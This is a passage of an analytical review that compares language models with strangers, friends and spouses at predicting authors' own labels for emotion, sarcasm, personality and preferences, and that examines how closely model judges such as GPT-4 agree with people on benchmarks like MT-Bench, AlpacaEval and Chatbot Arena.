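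The allowance, ε, makes sense when the aim is to save money, but it lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. In tests of four models on ten datasets, every model failed on all but one dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3. Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero for claims that a model outperforms people.

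The procedure requires the same people to label a common set of items. Large projects often spread the work over many people who each label a few items, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their method repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and checks how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if alpha reliably stays within an allowance, which for panels of three is

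ε = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If people agree at 0.60, for example, replacing one of them may lower alpha to 0.56.

Of the 20 datasets in the study, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, each on the datasets whose format it could handle. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. That rose to 95 when each model could use its best prompt, although trying more prompts gives more chances to pass by luck. One dataset of simple images has known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate set-ups did.

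The allowance grows as people disagree more, so passing the test means little when they hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### A test that the author can fail

Both procedures measure how closely a model's labels match a panel's. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in their test always gives the panel's majority label, so it would repeat every mistake that most of the panel makes.

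Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 posts including 30 dry jokes, each of three moderators now mistakes a joke for an insult 90% of the time but still labels a plain post correctly 90% of the time. When one moderator is left out, a model that takes every post at face value will, on average, agree with the other two more than the left-out moderator does on about 8 posts, and less on almost none. The model would usually pass the test even with no allowance for cost.

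If the posts' authors took the same test as one more annotator, they would fail it, even though they know the right label for every post and the face-value model passes. They would be closer to the other two moderators on only about 6 of the 100 posts, while the moderator left out would be closer on about 22. That 16-point gap is more than the allowance for crowdworkers or trained annotators. It is less than the 20 points allowed for experts, but not by enough to pass with 100 posts.

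Passing the test therefore justifies replacing one member of this panel with the model for a job that depends on the panel's shared judgment. It is not evidence about what authors meant. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people.

A model can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. In real ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing each group separately can reveal such disagreement, but it can't reveal disagreement with an author whose meaning differs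 from the common reading, because no group of raters represents that meaning.

### When uninformed outsiders are the right baseline

A defender of the image contest could reply that the strangers' ignorance doesn't matter to a company that would otherwise hire such strangers to predict what users like. The company needs to know whether a model predicts this better than they do. Strangers who knew each user's purpose would be the wrong baseline, because the company couldn't hire any.

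This seems right about the hiring decision, provided that the target is the author's label. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of their test for cases where only one expert is available. The expert's labels become the target, and the test compares how well the model and non-experts match them. If the author takes the expert's place, a pass would mean that the model can replace an outsider who has to guess the author's label.

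The outsiders in the test then have to resemble the ones the model would replace. Those in the image contest were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who may be better or worse at the task than paid annotators. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model look good by choosing weak non-experts, and that their statistics cannot prevent this. The working conditions should match too. If hired annotators could normally zoom in or look something up, a baseline measured without those options understates what the company would lose by replacing them.

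The reply also depends on the author being out of reach. The author of an old post may have left the platform, but a person who has just typed a prompt is still there, waiting for a picture. An application can show this person both images or ask what the picture is for. If it uses a model's guess instead, that guess should be compared with the author's own answer, and doing better than strangers does not justify failing to ask.

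A claim that a model understands authors better than people do needs a comparison in which both have the relevant facts. In the earlier example of polished and literal images, an outsider scored 56.5% and the model 68%. If each author added a note saying which kind of image they wanted, and both judges followed it, both would score 95%. The model's 11.5-point lead would disappear without any change in either judge's skill.

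Real judges would not follow such notes perfectly, and a model might use them better than a stranger would. Researchers can check this by testing both the model and the human judges with and without the note. Scores without the note help show whether the model could replace uninformed outsiders, while scores with it show who is better at applying what the author has said. Friends and spouses would be an even harder baseline to beat because they already know much about the author.

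## Predicting what authors feel, mean and like

Outsiders differ in how well they know an author. They may share the author's age and background, have read the author's earlier posts, or be married to the author. If outsiders misjudge authors because they lack context, people with more context should come closer to the author's own report, and a model's lead over them should shrink.

### Emotions in social media posts

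Li and colleagues tested a weak form of closeness to the author, demographic similarity. They recruited 123 American social media users, who sent in screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year. These users ticked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same screenshot. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the same screenshots and much the same instructions.

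| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Dissimilar annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The scores average over emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Sharing the author's background raised the human F1 by only 0.04. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race helped even less, and their median F1 per post stayed at 0.40. All three groups still missed a lot when the team merged the list into seven broad emotions (last column), so the errors were not just confusions between similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

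Precision was nearly equal, so the models' lead came from recall. For every 100 emotions that authors ticked, the models ticked roughly 130, of which 50 matched. The similar annotators ticked about 75, of which 29 matched. The models also called only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors and just over 4% for each group of annotators. Ticking more emotions raises recall but usually lowers precision. Here precision did not fall, because the models' additional guesses were about as accurate as the annotators' smaller set.

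Some of the recall gap comes from how the team pooled the labels. An emotion counted only if a majority of the three similar annotators, the three dissimilar annotators or the five models ticked it. Suppose an author was proud, and each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of noticing. The chance that at least two of them tick "pride" is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

so voting cuts recall from 30% to about 22%. Voting costs much less when the voters nearly always give the same answer. The five models were unanimous on 84% of their decisions, and the six people on 70%. If three annotators each tick a different emotion, their joint answer is empty and scores zero, which may help to explain why the dissimilar annotators' median F1 per post was exactly 0.

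The similar annotators had a recall of 0.39 when scored one at a time, and the dissimilar ones 0.35. These figures are averages over posts, not emotions, so they are only roughly comparable with the table. Precision was lower without voting, and F1 was almost unchanged, at 0.30 and 0.28. Pooling therefore seems to exaggerate the models' lead in recall without explaining their lead in F1. A looser rule, such as counting any emotion that one annotator in three ticked, might have raised the annotators' scores more.

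Similar annotators did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. Both people and models did well on posts that named the emotion, for instance with "happy" or "thank you", and badly on posts with few verbal clues. For example, one author introduced a pet ringneck dove called Toki in a single cheerful line and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many of the worst mismatches were Reddit replies whose screenshots left out the conversation, which is ordinary context that a researcher could have given to both people and models.

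Authors' labels contain noise too. Two team members judged that 9.2% of the labels made no sense given the post. The team kept these labels because only the author could know the right one. Authors labelled each post once, so it is unknown how consistently they would label the same post again, or how far 0.40 is from the best possible score.

### Newer models and fuller stories

In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and much richer material. They asked 1,000 people in the United States and Britain to describe a recent emotional event. A chatbot interviewed each person and assembled the answers into a story of about 95 words, which the person could correct. Each person then ticked the positive and negative emotions they had felt and rated how strong each kind had been. For 500 of the stories, five strangers read the text and guessed the answers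 of the story's author.

| Measure | Average single reader | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions: average F1 per story | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Positive emotions: average F1 per story | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Positive emotions: F1 over all labels together | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Error in strength of negative emotion (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Error in strength of positive emotion (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

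Sun and colleagues scored readers individually, so voting can't explain the models' lead on negative emotions. On positive emotions, the readers scored well above the models on one version of F1 and level with them on another. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration, so the older models' tendency to tick emotions generously, which helped them on social media posts, did not carry over. These models are therefore better than people at reading emotions only for some emotions and on some measures, and the people in the comparison were strangers to the writers.

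The study also directly tested the effect of missing context. Besides their emotions, authors had rated how they saw the event: how much it mattered, how certain the outcome was, how much control they had and who was responsible. When Claude received these ratings, its error on the strength of positive emotion fell from 0.21 to 0.17, and its error on negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.21. GPT-5.2 also improved. The benefit was less clear for choosing emotion labels, where F1 per story hardly changed.

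The team then had the models write their own account of how the author probably saw the event and use it instead of the author's ratings. This made most predictions worse. F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.2, and the generated accounts tended to exaggerate emotions. So the authors' ratings helped because they contained facts that the story lacked, which extra reasoning couldn't supply. The human readers never saw these facts, so the study can't show whether people would have used them better than the models did.

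### Feelings that never reach the page

In Li and colleagues' study, authors reread their own posts and ticked what the posts *expressed*, which is easier for outsiders to judge than what the author felt at the time. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) provide evidence from two collections of recorded speech that the difference matters. They measured agreement by concordance correlation, which works like ordinary correlation but also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

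In the first collection, people spoke for about two minutes and rated their feelings straight afterwards. Agreement between observers' and speakers' ratings was 0.35 on how positive the feeling was and −0.18 on how calm or excited the speaker was. In the second, actors watched recordings of themselves before rating them, and agreement was 0.78 and 0.56. Acting probably explains some of the difference, since actors try to make emotions visible. But people who watch themselves on video are also partly observers, and an author who rereads an old post may be too.

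Models trained on observers' labels had the same problem. On the natural speech, the best ones agreed with observers at 0.64 on positivity and 0.48 on excitement. Agreement with the speakers was at most about 0.35 and 0.13, even for models with some further training on actors' own reports. On positivity, the observers' agreement with the speakers was similar, which suggests that much of what the speakers felt was not in the recording.

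Outsiders did much better on some recordings than on others. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how personally significant each speaker's subject was. For natural speech, the model's predictions of positivity agreed with the speakers at about 0.8 at the highest significance rating and at almost zero at the lowest ratings. The same model made both the ratings and the predictions, so it may partly have given high ratings to recordings that were easier for it to predict. Still, people plausibly reveal more when they talk about something that matters to them.

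People also hide feelings out of politeness or habit. In the customer-service chats from *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), some customers reported feeling annoyed when they wrote messages that outside annotators read as neutral.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Sarcasm is a cleaner test than emotion because authors usually know whether they were being sarcastic. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) had people label their own tweets, then had three strangers label each tweet in the test set and took the majority label.

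| Author's label | Strangers' vote: sarcastic | Strangers' vote: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The strangers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Their accuracy was 83%, barely above the 81% they would have got by calling every tweet sincere. Their F1 score for sarcasm was 0.62.

Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels for sarcasm should not be trusted. They also point to the low agreement among the strangers, whose pairwise kappas were between 0.36 and 0.39. But the counts in the table give a kappa of 0.51 between the strangers' vote and the authors. The vote therefore agreed with the authors better than any two strangers agreed with each other, as expected if much of the strangers' disagreement was noise that voting removed. Outsiders do detect a good deal of intended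 sarcasm. A stronger objection to their labels is that a model trained on them will treat 50 sincere tweets as sarcastic, alongside 61 that really are.

An author's past writing can help models predict intended sarcasm. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) describes models that receive a numerical summary of the author's history along with the tweet. This history helped predict whether authors had tagged their own tweets as sarcastic, but not whether annotators would perceive sarcasm. A researcher who scored such a model only against annotators' labels might wrongly conclude that knowing the author makes no difference.

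### Personality judged by friends, families and spouses

None of the outsiders so far had met the author. The best-known study comparing a model with people who had is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou and colleagues, 2015). In it, 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had publicly endorsed, while Facebook friends filled in a questionnaire about them. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' judgments at 0.49, so the model explained about 31% of the variance in the scores and the friends' judgments about 24%.

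The model needed more Likes to beat people who knew the volunteer better. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* gives the thresholds.

| Person who judged the volunteer | Likes the model needed to do better |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, so the model would typically have beaten a parent but not a spouse. This is the clearest evidence that acquaintance improves human judgments, and it also shows how easily a model with the right records can match them.

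Friends relied on memories of the person, while the model had the person's list of Likes and had been trained on other volunteers' Likes and questionnaire answers. Its training therefore used the same questionnaire that supplied the target label, whereas a friend had to work out from years of impressions how someone else would use a rating scale. A friend may understand a shy person well and still not guess that this person ticks "agree" where others would tick "strongly agree".

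Youyou and colleagues partly answer this objection. The computer's judgments also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. Familiarity with a form can't easily explain that. But Likes can reveal some of these outcomes directly rather than through personality, as when somebody likes a political party's page, so this is weaker evidence that the model inferred people's characters.

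### Jokes for a partner

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, chose jokes as a subject on which people should have the advantage over a recommender system. Cass Sunstein described an early version of the experiment in the Valley News (2016). Visitors who had come to a Chicago museum together, mostly friends or relatives, each rated the same 12 jokes. They then saw their partner's ratings of four of the jokes and predicted the other eight. A recommender system predicted the same eight ratings from the same four.

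Sunstein's account has 61 pairs, while a later summary, *It's No Joke*, has 75, of which 71% had known each other for more than five years. In that summary, the algorithm picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the humans. Yeomans and colleagues report that recommender systems beat strangers, friends and family.

The lead is small, and the algorithm had ratings of the same jokes by 454 people, which the partners lacked. From these it could learn which jokes nearly everybody likes and which jokes tend to appeal to the same people. Like the models that predicted group averages well, it could do well by relying on what most people like, while a wife who finds an unpopular joke hilarious may assume that her husband does too.

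A comparison that gave both sides the same context would have shown the partners each joke's average rating before they predicted. They might have ignored the ratings, since people often trust their own taste too much. Without that test, the result supports using the algorithm to recommend jokes, but it doesn't show that the algorithm had more information about a person than their partner did.

Knowing what most people prefer is also least useful for predicting the preferences of people who differ from them. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 experiment by Narayanashetty and colleagues in which even strangers outperformed automated recommenders for users with atypical tastes. Those users are in the same position as the authors who wanted the less popular of two pictures.

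### Language models and people who know the person

Both of those studies used purpose-built statistical models. The closest recent counterpart for language models is *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright and colleagues, 2026). More than 160 people recorded short daily video diaries or said aloud whatever was on their minds. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude read what each person said and answered a personality questionnaire as that person would. The models needed no training on other people's answers, so they lacked one advantage that the Facebook model had.

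The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* announced that the models' scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family do. The announcement also says that the study did not test how AI compares with friends or family. The comparison relies on typical levels of agreement from earlier research on other people. Agreement between friends' ratings and self-ratings varies with the questionnaire, the trait and the length of the friendship, so those earlier figures can't show that a model matched these participants' self-ratings better than their own friends would have. The study does show that a few minutes of someone's own talk can reveal a lot about their character.

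In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. Each had to choose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This baseline is easier to beat than it may sound, because the other person was a stranger who was not trying to predict anything. Someone who would trade income for a longer life counts as a bad predictor of those who wouldn't, even though they were only answering for themselves. A model can beat such a predictor by leaning towards the popular choice. Comparing the model with a husband or wife who tried to guess the person's answer would be much more informative.

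When a patient can no longer speak and a relative has to decide about treatment, doctors often need a guess at what the patient would want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that AI might predict patients' wishes more reliably than relatives do, but says research hasn't yet established how the two compare. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, which limits how well either AI or relatives can predict them.

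### What acquaintance adds

Research on these relatives suggests that closeness can make them more confident without making them much more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reviews evidence that relatives whom patients had formally appointed to decide for them were no more accurate than others, and that earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not significantly improve accuracy either. The conversations did make relatives less likely to answer that they didn't know. Perhaps the conversations were too general to reveal whether patients would want the specific treatments that researchers later asked about.

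The Facebook thresholds show the opposite pattern, with spouses well ahead of colleagues, probably because the target is different. Personality summarizes how someone behaves on thousands of occasions, many of which a spouse has seen. A wish about one treatment, the mood behind one post or the purpose of one picture depends more on the particular case. A friend of the teddy bear author might know that she designs games but not that this bear is for her nephew's birthday. Knowing someone should therefore help more in judging stable tastes and traits than in judging a single prompt, unless the friend also knows what led to it. None of the studies of emotion or sarcasm tested friends, so this remains a guess for posts.

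The two models that beat friends and relatives had many other people's answers to the same questions, which language models usually don't have. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four language models predicted individuals' answers to the General Social Survey no better than a lookup table based on demographics, which was right 58.9% of the time. A simple statistical model trained on other respondents reached 62.2%. On questions about values from a second survey, the language models did clearly worse than the table.

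A person's own answers help a language model predict their other answers, but the model can use them shallowly. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave three models some of a person's answers to surveys about automated and light electric vehicles and had them predict the rest. The models did worse as the share of known answers shrank, and on one survey they ended up doing only as well as a method that finds the most similarly worded question and reuses the person's answer to it. A spouse might have little trouble predicting the answer to a question unlike any of the others, but neither survey tested spouses.

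## Preference judgments on language-model answers

To improve a chatbot, developers need to know which of two answers a user would prefer, for thousands of pairs of answers. The user who wrote the prompt is often no longer available to ask, so developers rely on the judgments of hired workers, graduate students and other language models. Some of the best-known claims that models judge as well as people come from this work.

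### Labellers who infer what a customer wanted

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had chosen with a screening test, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI asked them to infer as best they could what the customer had wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

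These labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

OpenAI then trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score. It learns from pairs of answers much as PickScore learns from pairs of images, and it also gets no information about the person who wrote the prompt. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. So it agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other.

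None of these figures measures how often anyone picked the answer the customer would have picked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended. Early in the project, labellers also judged whether answers were potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the answers.

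The labellers' missing context probably doesn't undermine the main InstructGPT result. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 85% of the time, and an answer that attempts the task is better for almost any purpose than one that doesn't. The missing context matters more when both answers are competent and differ in length, tone or level.

### Votes by the people who wrote the prompts

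On Chatbot Arena, a public website, the prompt's author also judges the answers. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and can continue the conversation before voting that the first is better, the second is better, they tie or both are bad. These votes are first-party labels, like the choices in Pick-a-Pic.

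In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the quality of the votes. They sampled 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and did the same for contests between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They could use a search engine to check facts and took three to five minutes per contest. GPT-4 judged the same answers.

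| Who is compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Author and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Author and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Author and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

In this small version of design 1, outsiders and a model both tried to match the author. GPT-4 did better than one expert and worse than the other in both sets of contests. With so few contests, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the fairest conclusion is that GPT-4 was about as good as the experts.

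In the first set, the experts agreed with each other far more than with the authors. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to authors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, since the experts checked facts and most authors probably didn't. The gap also nearly disappears in the second set, where the weaker model was more capable than the weaker model in the first set and presumably made fewer errors for an author to miss.

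But neither expert knew what the authors wanted, so they may have made some of the same mistakes about it. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 89.4% and 86.9% of contests, and the authors did in 81.2%. If few of the authors' votes were ties, a rule that always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have matched the authors more often than either expert or GPT-4 did. The judges could not have used this rule, because the answers carried no names. Some authors may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer, such as wanting a short answer.

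Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the prompt authors the experts' fact-checks and letting them vote again. Authors who switched had missed something, while those who kept their vote could explain what they wanted. A prompt's author is an authority on what they wanted but not on whether a date in the answer is correct.

Votes on the Arena may also reflect unusual purposes. Chiang and colleagues expect its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who want to try out the latest models. Such users might type a riddle to see which model solves it, rather than because they need the answer.

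### MT-Bench

The most influential claim that a model judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six models. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, each judge at least 20 questions. GPT-4 agreed with these judges 85% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 81% of the time.

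These figures cover only the first question in each conversation and leave out ties. The full results are more mixed. The last two rows of the table use votes by members of the research team, which Zheng and colleagues list separately.

| Who is compared | First question, no ties | First question, with ties | Follow-up, no ties | Follow-up, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeller | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
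| Two labellers | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and a researcher | 92% | 69% | 88% | 66% |
| A labeller and a researcher | 83% | 65% | 86% | 68% |

Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons, and it filters GPT-4's judgments differently from people's. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted a tie whenever its verdicts conflicted. This precaution was sensible, because in a test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. But the 85% therefore excludes every pair on which GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts, while the labellers judged each pair only once, so their inconsistencies could not be filtered out in this way.

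The 81% comes from 479 comparisons between labellers, and the 85% from 859 between GPT-4 and a labeller. If all the comparisons were independent, the 4-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. But they all concern the same 80 questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A judge can also exceed human–human agreement just by making fewer careless errors, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the highest agreement any judge could reach with these labellers. They compare each labeller with the majority, which gives 90% on the first question, excluding ties. This estimate is somewhat high because each labeller's own vote counts toward the majority. GPT-4's 85% is about halfway between that limit and the agreement between two labellers.

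Slips do not explain all of the disagreement. When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases but wanted to change their vote in only 34%. So in roughly 40% of the disagreements, a labeller found GPT-4's explanation reasonable and still preferred their own choice.

The research team wrote the questions, so its members were the closest thing to authors. On first questions without ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time and labellers agreed with them 83% of the time. This lead is twice as large as the well-known one, but it rests on only 201 and 262 comparisons. The member who voted on a question may not have written it. The team also wrote GPT-4's instructions, so GPT-4 may have had a better description of the team's standards than the labellers could infer. On follow-up questions,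 GPT-4 led by 2 points when ties were excluded and trailed by 2 points when they were included.

The MT-Bench questions also had little private purpose behind them for a judge to miss. One task was to find f(2) for a given formula, and another was to write a travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. Presumably nobody on the team needed the blog post. A real traveller would know who would read it and what had happened on the trip, and might reject a lively post that got the mood wrong. MT-Bench therefore gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could judge answers to general questions roughly as well as a graduate student, but it can't show how well either would judge for a person with a particular need.

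### AlpacaEval

*AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of chatbots also from 2023, uses a cleaner comparison. Four crowdworkers judged pairs of answers to each of about 650 instructions. Its developers scored people by checking each person's label against the majority of the other three, then averaging over all four. They also scored models against majorities of three, so neither people nor models were scored against a single person's label.

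| Judge | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's own prompt | 69.2% |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% |

GPT-4 led the average crowdworker by 3.5 points, and the crowdworker led a rule that counts characters by the same margin. The standard error of each score is up to about 1.9 points, so some of GPT-4's lead may be due to chance. The lead also depended on the prompt. With three other prompts, GPT-4 scored 66.9%, 66.4% and 65.3%, the last slightly below the average crowdworker's score. Choosing the best prompt on the same instructions used for the final score tends to inflate that prompt's score.

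In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected labels by asking crowdworkers to pick one of two answers, with no option to call a tie. Forcing a choice keeps all the comparisons, but workers with no preference have to pick at random, which is probably one reason the scores are so much lower than MT-Bench's figures without ties.

Dubois and colleagues chose their panel by testing 34 workers on 25 questions and keeping the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. The labels therefore reflect the preferences of people selected for sharing the researchers' taste. These workers may still have had habits that the researchers would not endorse. AlpacaEval's developers warn that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy, and when one answer was clearly longer, people chose it 64% of the time.

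Nobody on the panel had written the instructions, which came from five existing datasets. One instruction was "What are some toys I can buy my kids for imaginative play?" The parent knows the children's ages, what they already own and the budget. A crowdworker and GPT-4 have none of this information, so both could reasonably prefer a long list with something for every age. But the parent of a baby might prefer three suitable ideas.

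AlpacaEval's result supports using GPT-4 in place of one of these crowdworkers to compare chatbots during development, particularly because 1,000 judgments cost about $14 from GPT-4 and $300 from crowdworkers. AlpacaEval's developers advise against relying on it for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### Model judges in 2025 and 2026

The models have improved much since GPT-4, but their agreement with people still varies widely between tasks. Model judges do best when they have a clear standard to apply, such as the reference answers in *Judge's Verdict*. In the 2026 tests by Omar and colleagues, most combinations of model and dataset failed with a standard prompt.

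*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of longer conversations, describes similar variation. MedMT-Bench, a medical benchmark, reports high agreement between model judges and people when the judges follow carefully designed rubrics. ADVERSA found that a judge's reliability can drift over successive rounds of a conversation in which someone tries to make a chatbot misbehave. Judges also still favour answers because of their position or format.

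Models from the JudgeLM project agreed with another model's judgments more than 90% of the time, which is among the highest agreement figures, but they had been trained to imitate those judgments. A high score therefore shows successful copying, and repeating the other model's mistakes about people's preferences would count as correct.

### Giving the judge more context

Human annotators who choose between two answers often agree only about 65% of the time. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, trace this partly to facts that the prompt leaves out. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. If this explanation is right, a judge who knows the context should do much better.

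In one dataset, which answer is better depends entirely on context. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the restaurant trade. The student should prefer the first answer if the essay is for a nutrition class, but the second if it is for a business competition. Every pair of answers has two such contexts, so a judge who doesn't see the context can't score above 50% on average.

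GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% without context, as expected. Given a one-line criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", it scored 90%. Given a scenario from which it had to work out the criterion, it scored 75%. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios, so the scenarios contained enough information and GPT-4 Turbo failed to use some of it.

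A small model that the team trained on similar examples reached 98.5% and 96.2%. However, GPT-4 Turbo had written the prompts, contexts and answers, and the team had designed them to be clear. The experiment shows how much context *can* matter, but not how much of the disagreement between real annotators comes from missing context rather than noise.

Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of a judge who has to guess the context. Let Δ<sub>c</sub> be how much better one answer really is than the other in the true context c, and let Δ̂ be the judge's estimate of the same difference. If the judge guesses the context ĉ, then

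|Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>| ≤ |Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>c</sub>| + |Δ̂<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>|

The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even with the true context. The second is the additional error from guessing the wrong context. A more capable judge can reduce the first term, but the second remains as long as the prompt fits several purposes that call for different answers.

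The team also tested this on real votes, using 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts whose authors had preferred one of two answers. Nobody had recorded the authors' purposes, so the team had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. In a second version, the team also told GPT-4 which answer the author had chosen.

| Judge | No context | GPT-4's guess | GPT-4's guess after seeing the vote |
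|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| The team's own model | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |

A guessed context contains no new facts about the author, and for two of the three judges it added only about one point. GPT-4 Turbo gained five points, perhaps because the guess made it analyze the prompt more carefully. The scores in the last column are much higher, but the vote leaked into the description, so they don't measure the value of knowing the author's purpose. To measure that, researchers would have to ask authors what they wanted before showing them the answers.

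Even explicit context doesn't always change a judge's verdict. In another test, Pitis and colleagues told the judges to rate bad answers higher. In 39% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo still favoured the answer that the Arena author had preferred. If it had reversed all its usual verdicts, the figure would have been 28%.

### A judge with a description of the person

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person had chosen. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people in 75 countries, who rated the answers themselves. GPT-4 predicted these first-party labels with 73% accuracy.

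The descriptions probably contributed little to this. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the least informative item from each description, and the counts they report give 72.7% accuracy both with the full description and with that item alone. They observe that knowing someone is a doctor is little help in predicting their favourite drink. GPT-4 seems to have been predicting which answer most people would like. The full description helped more on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about people's views, where it raised accuracy from 59% to 63%. This is not surprising, because political views depend more on age and background than the choice between two chatbot answers does.

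They also compared GPT-4 with people on 300 of the survey questions. Three crowdworkers read each description and guessed the person's answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

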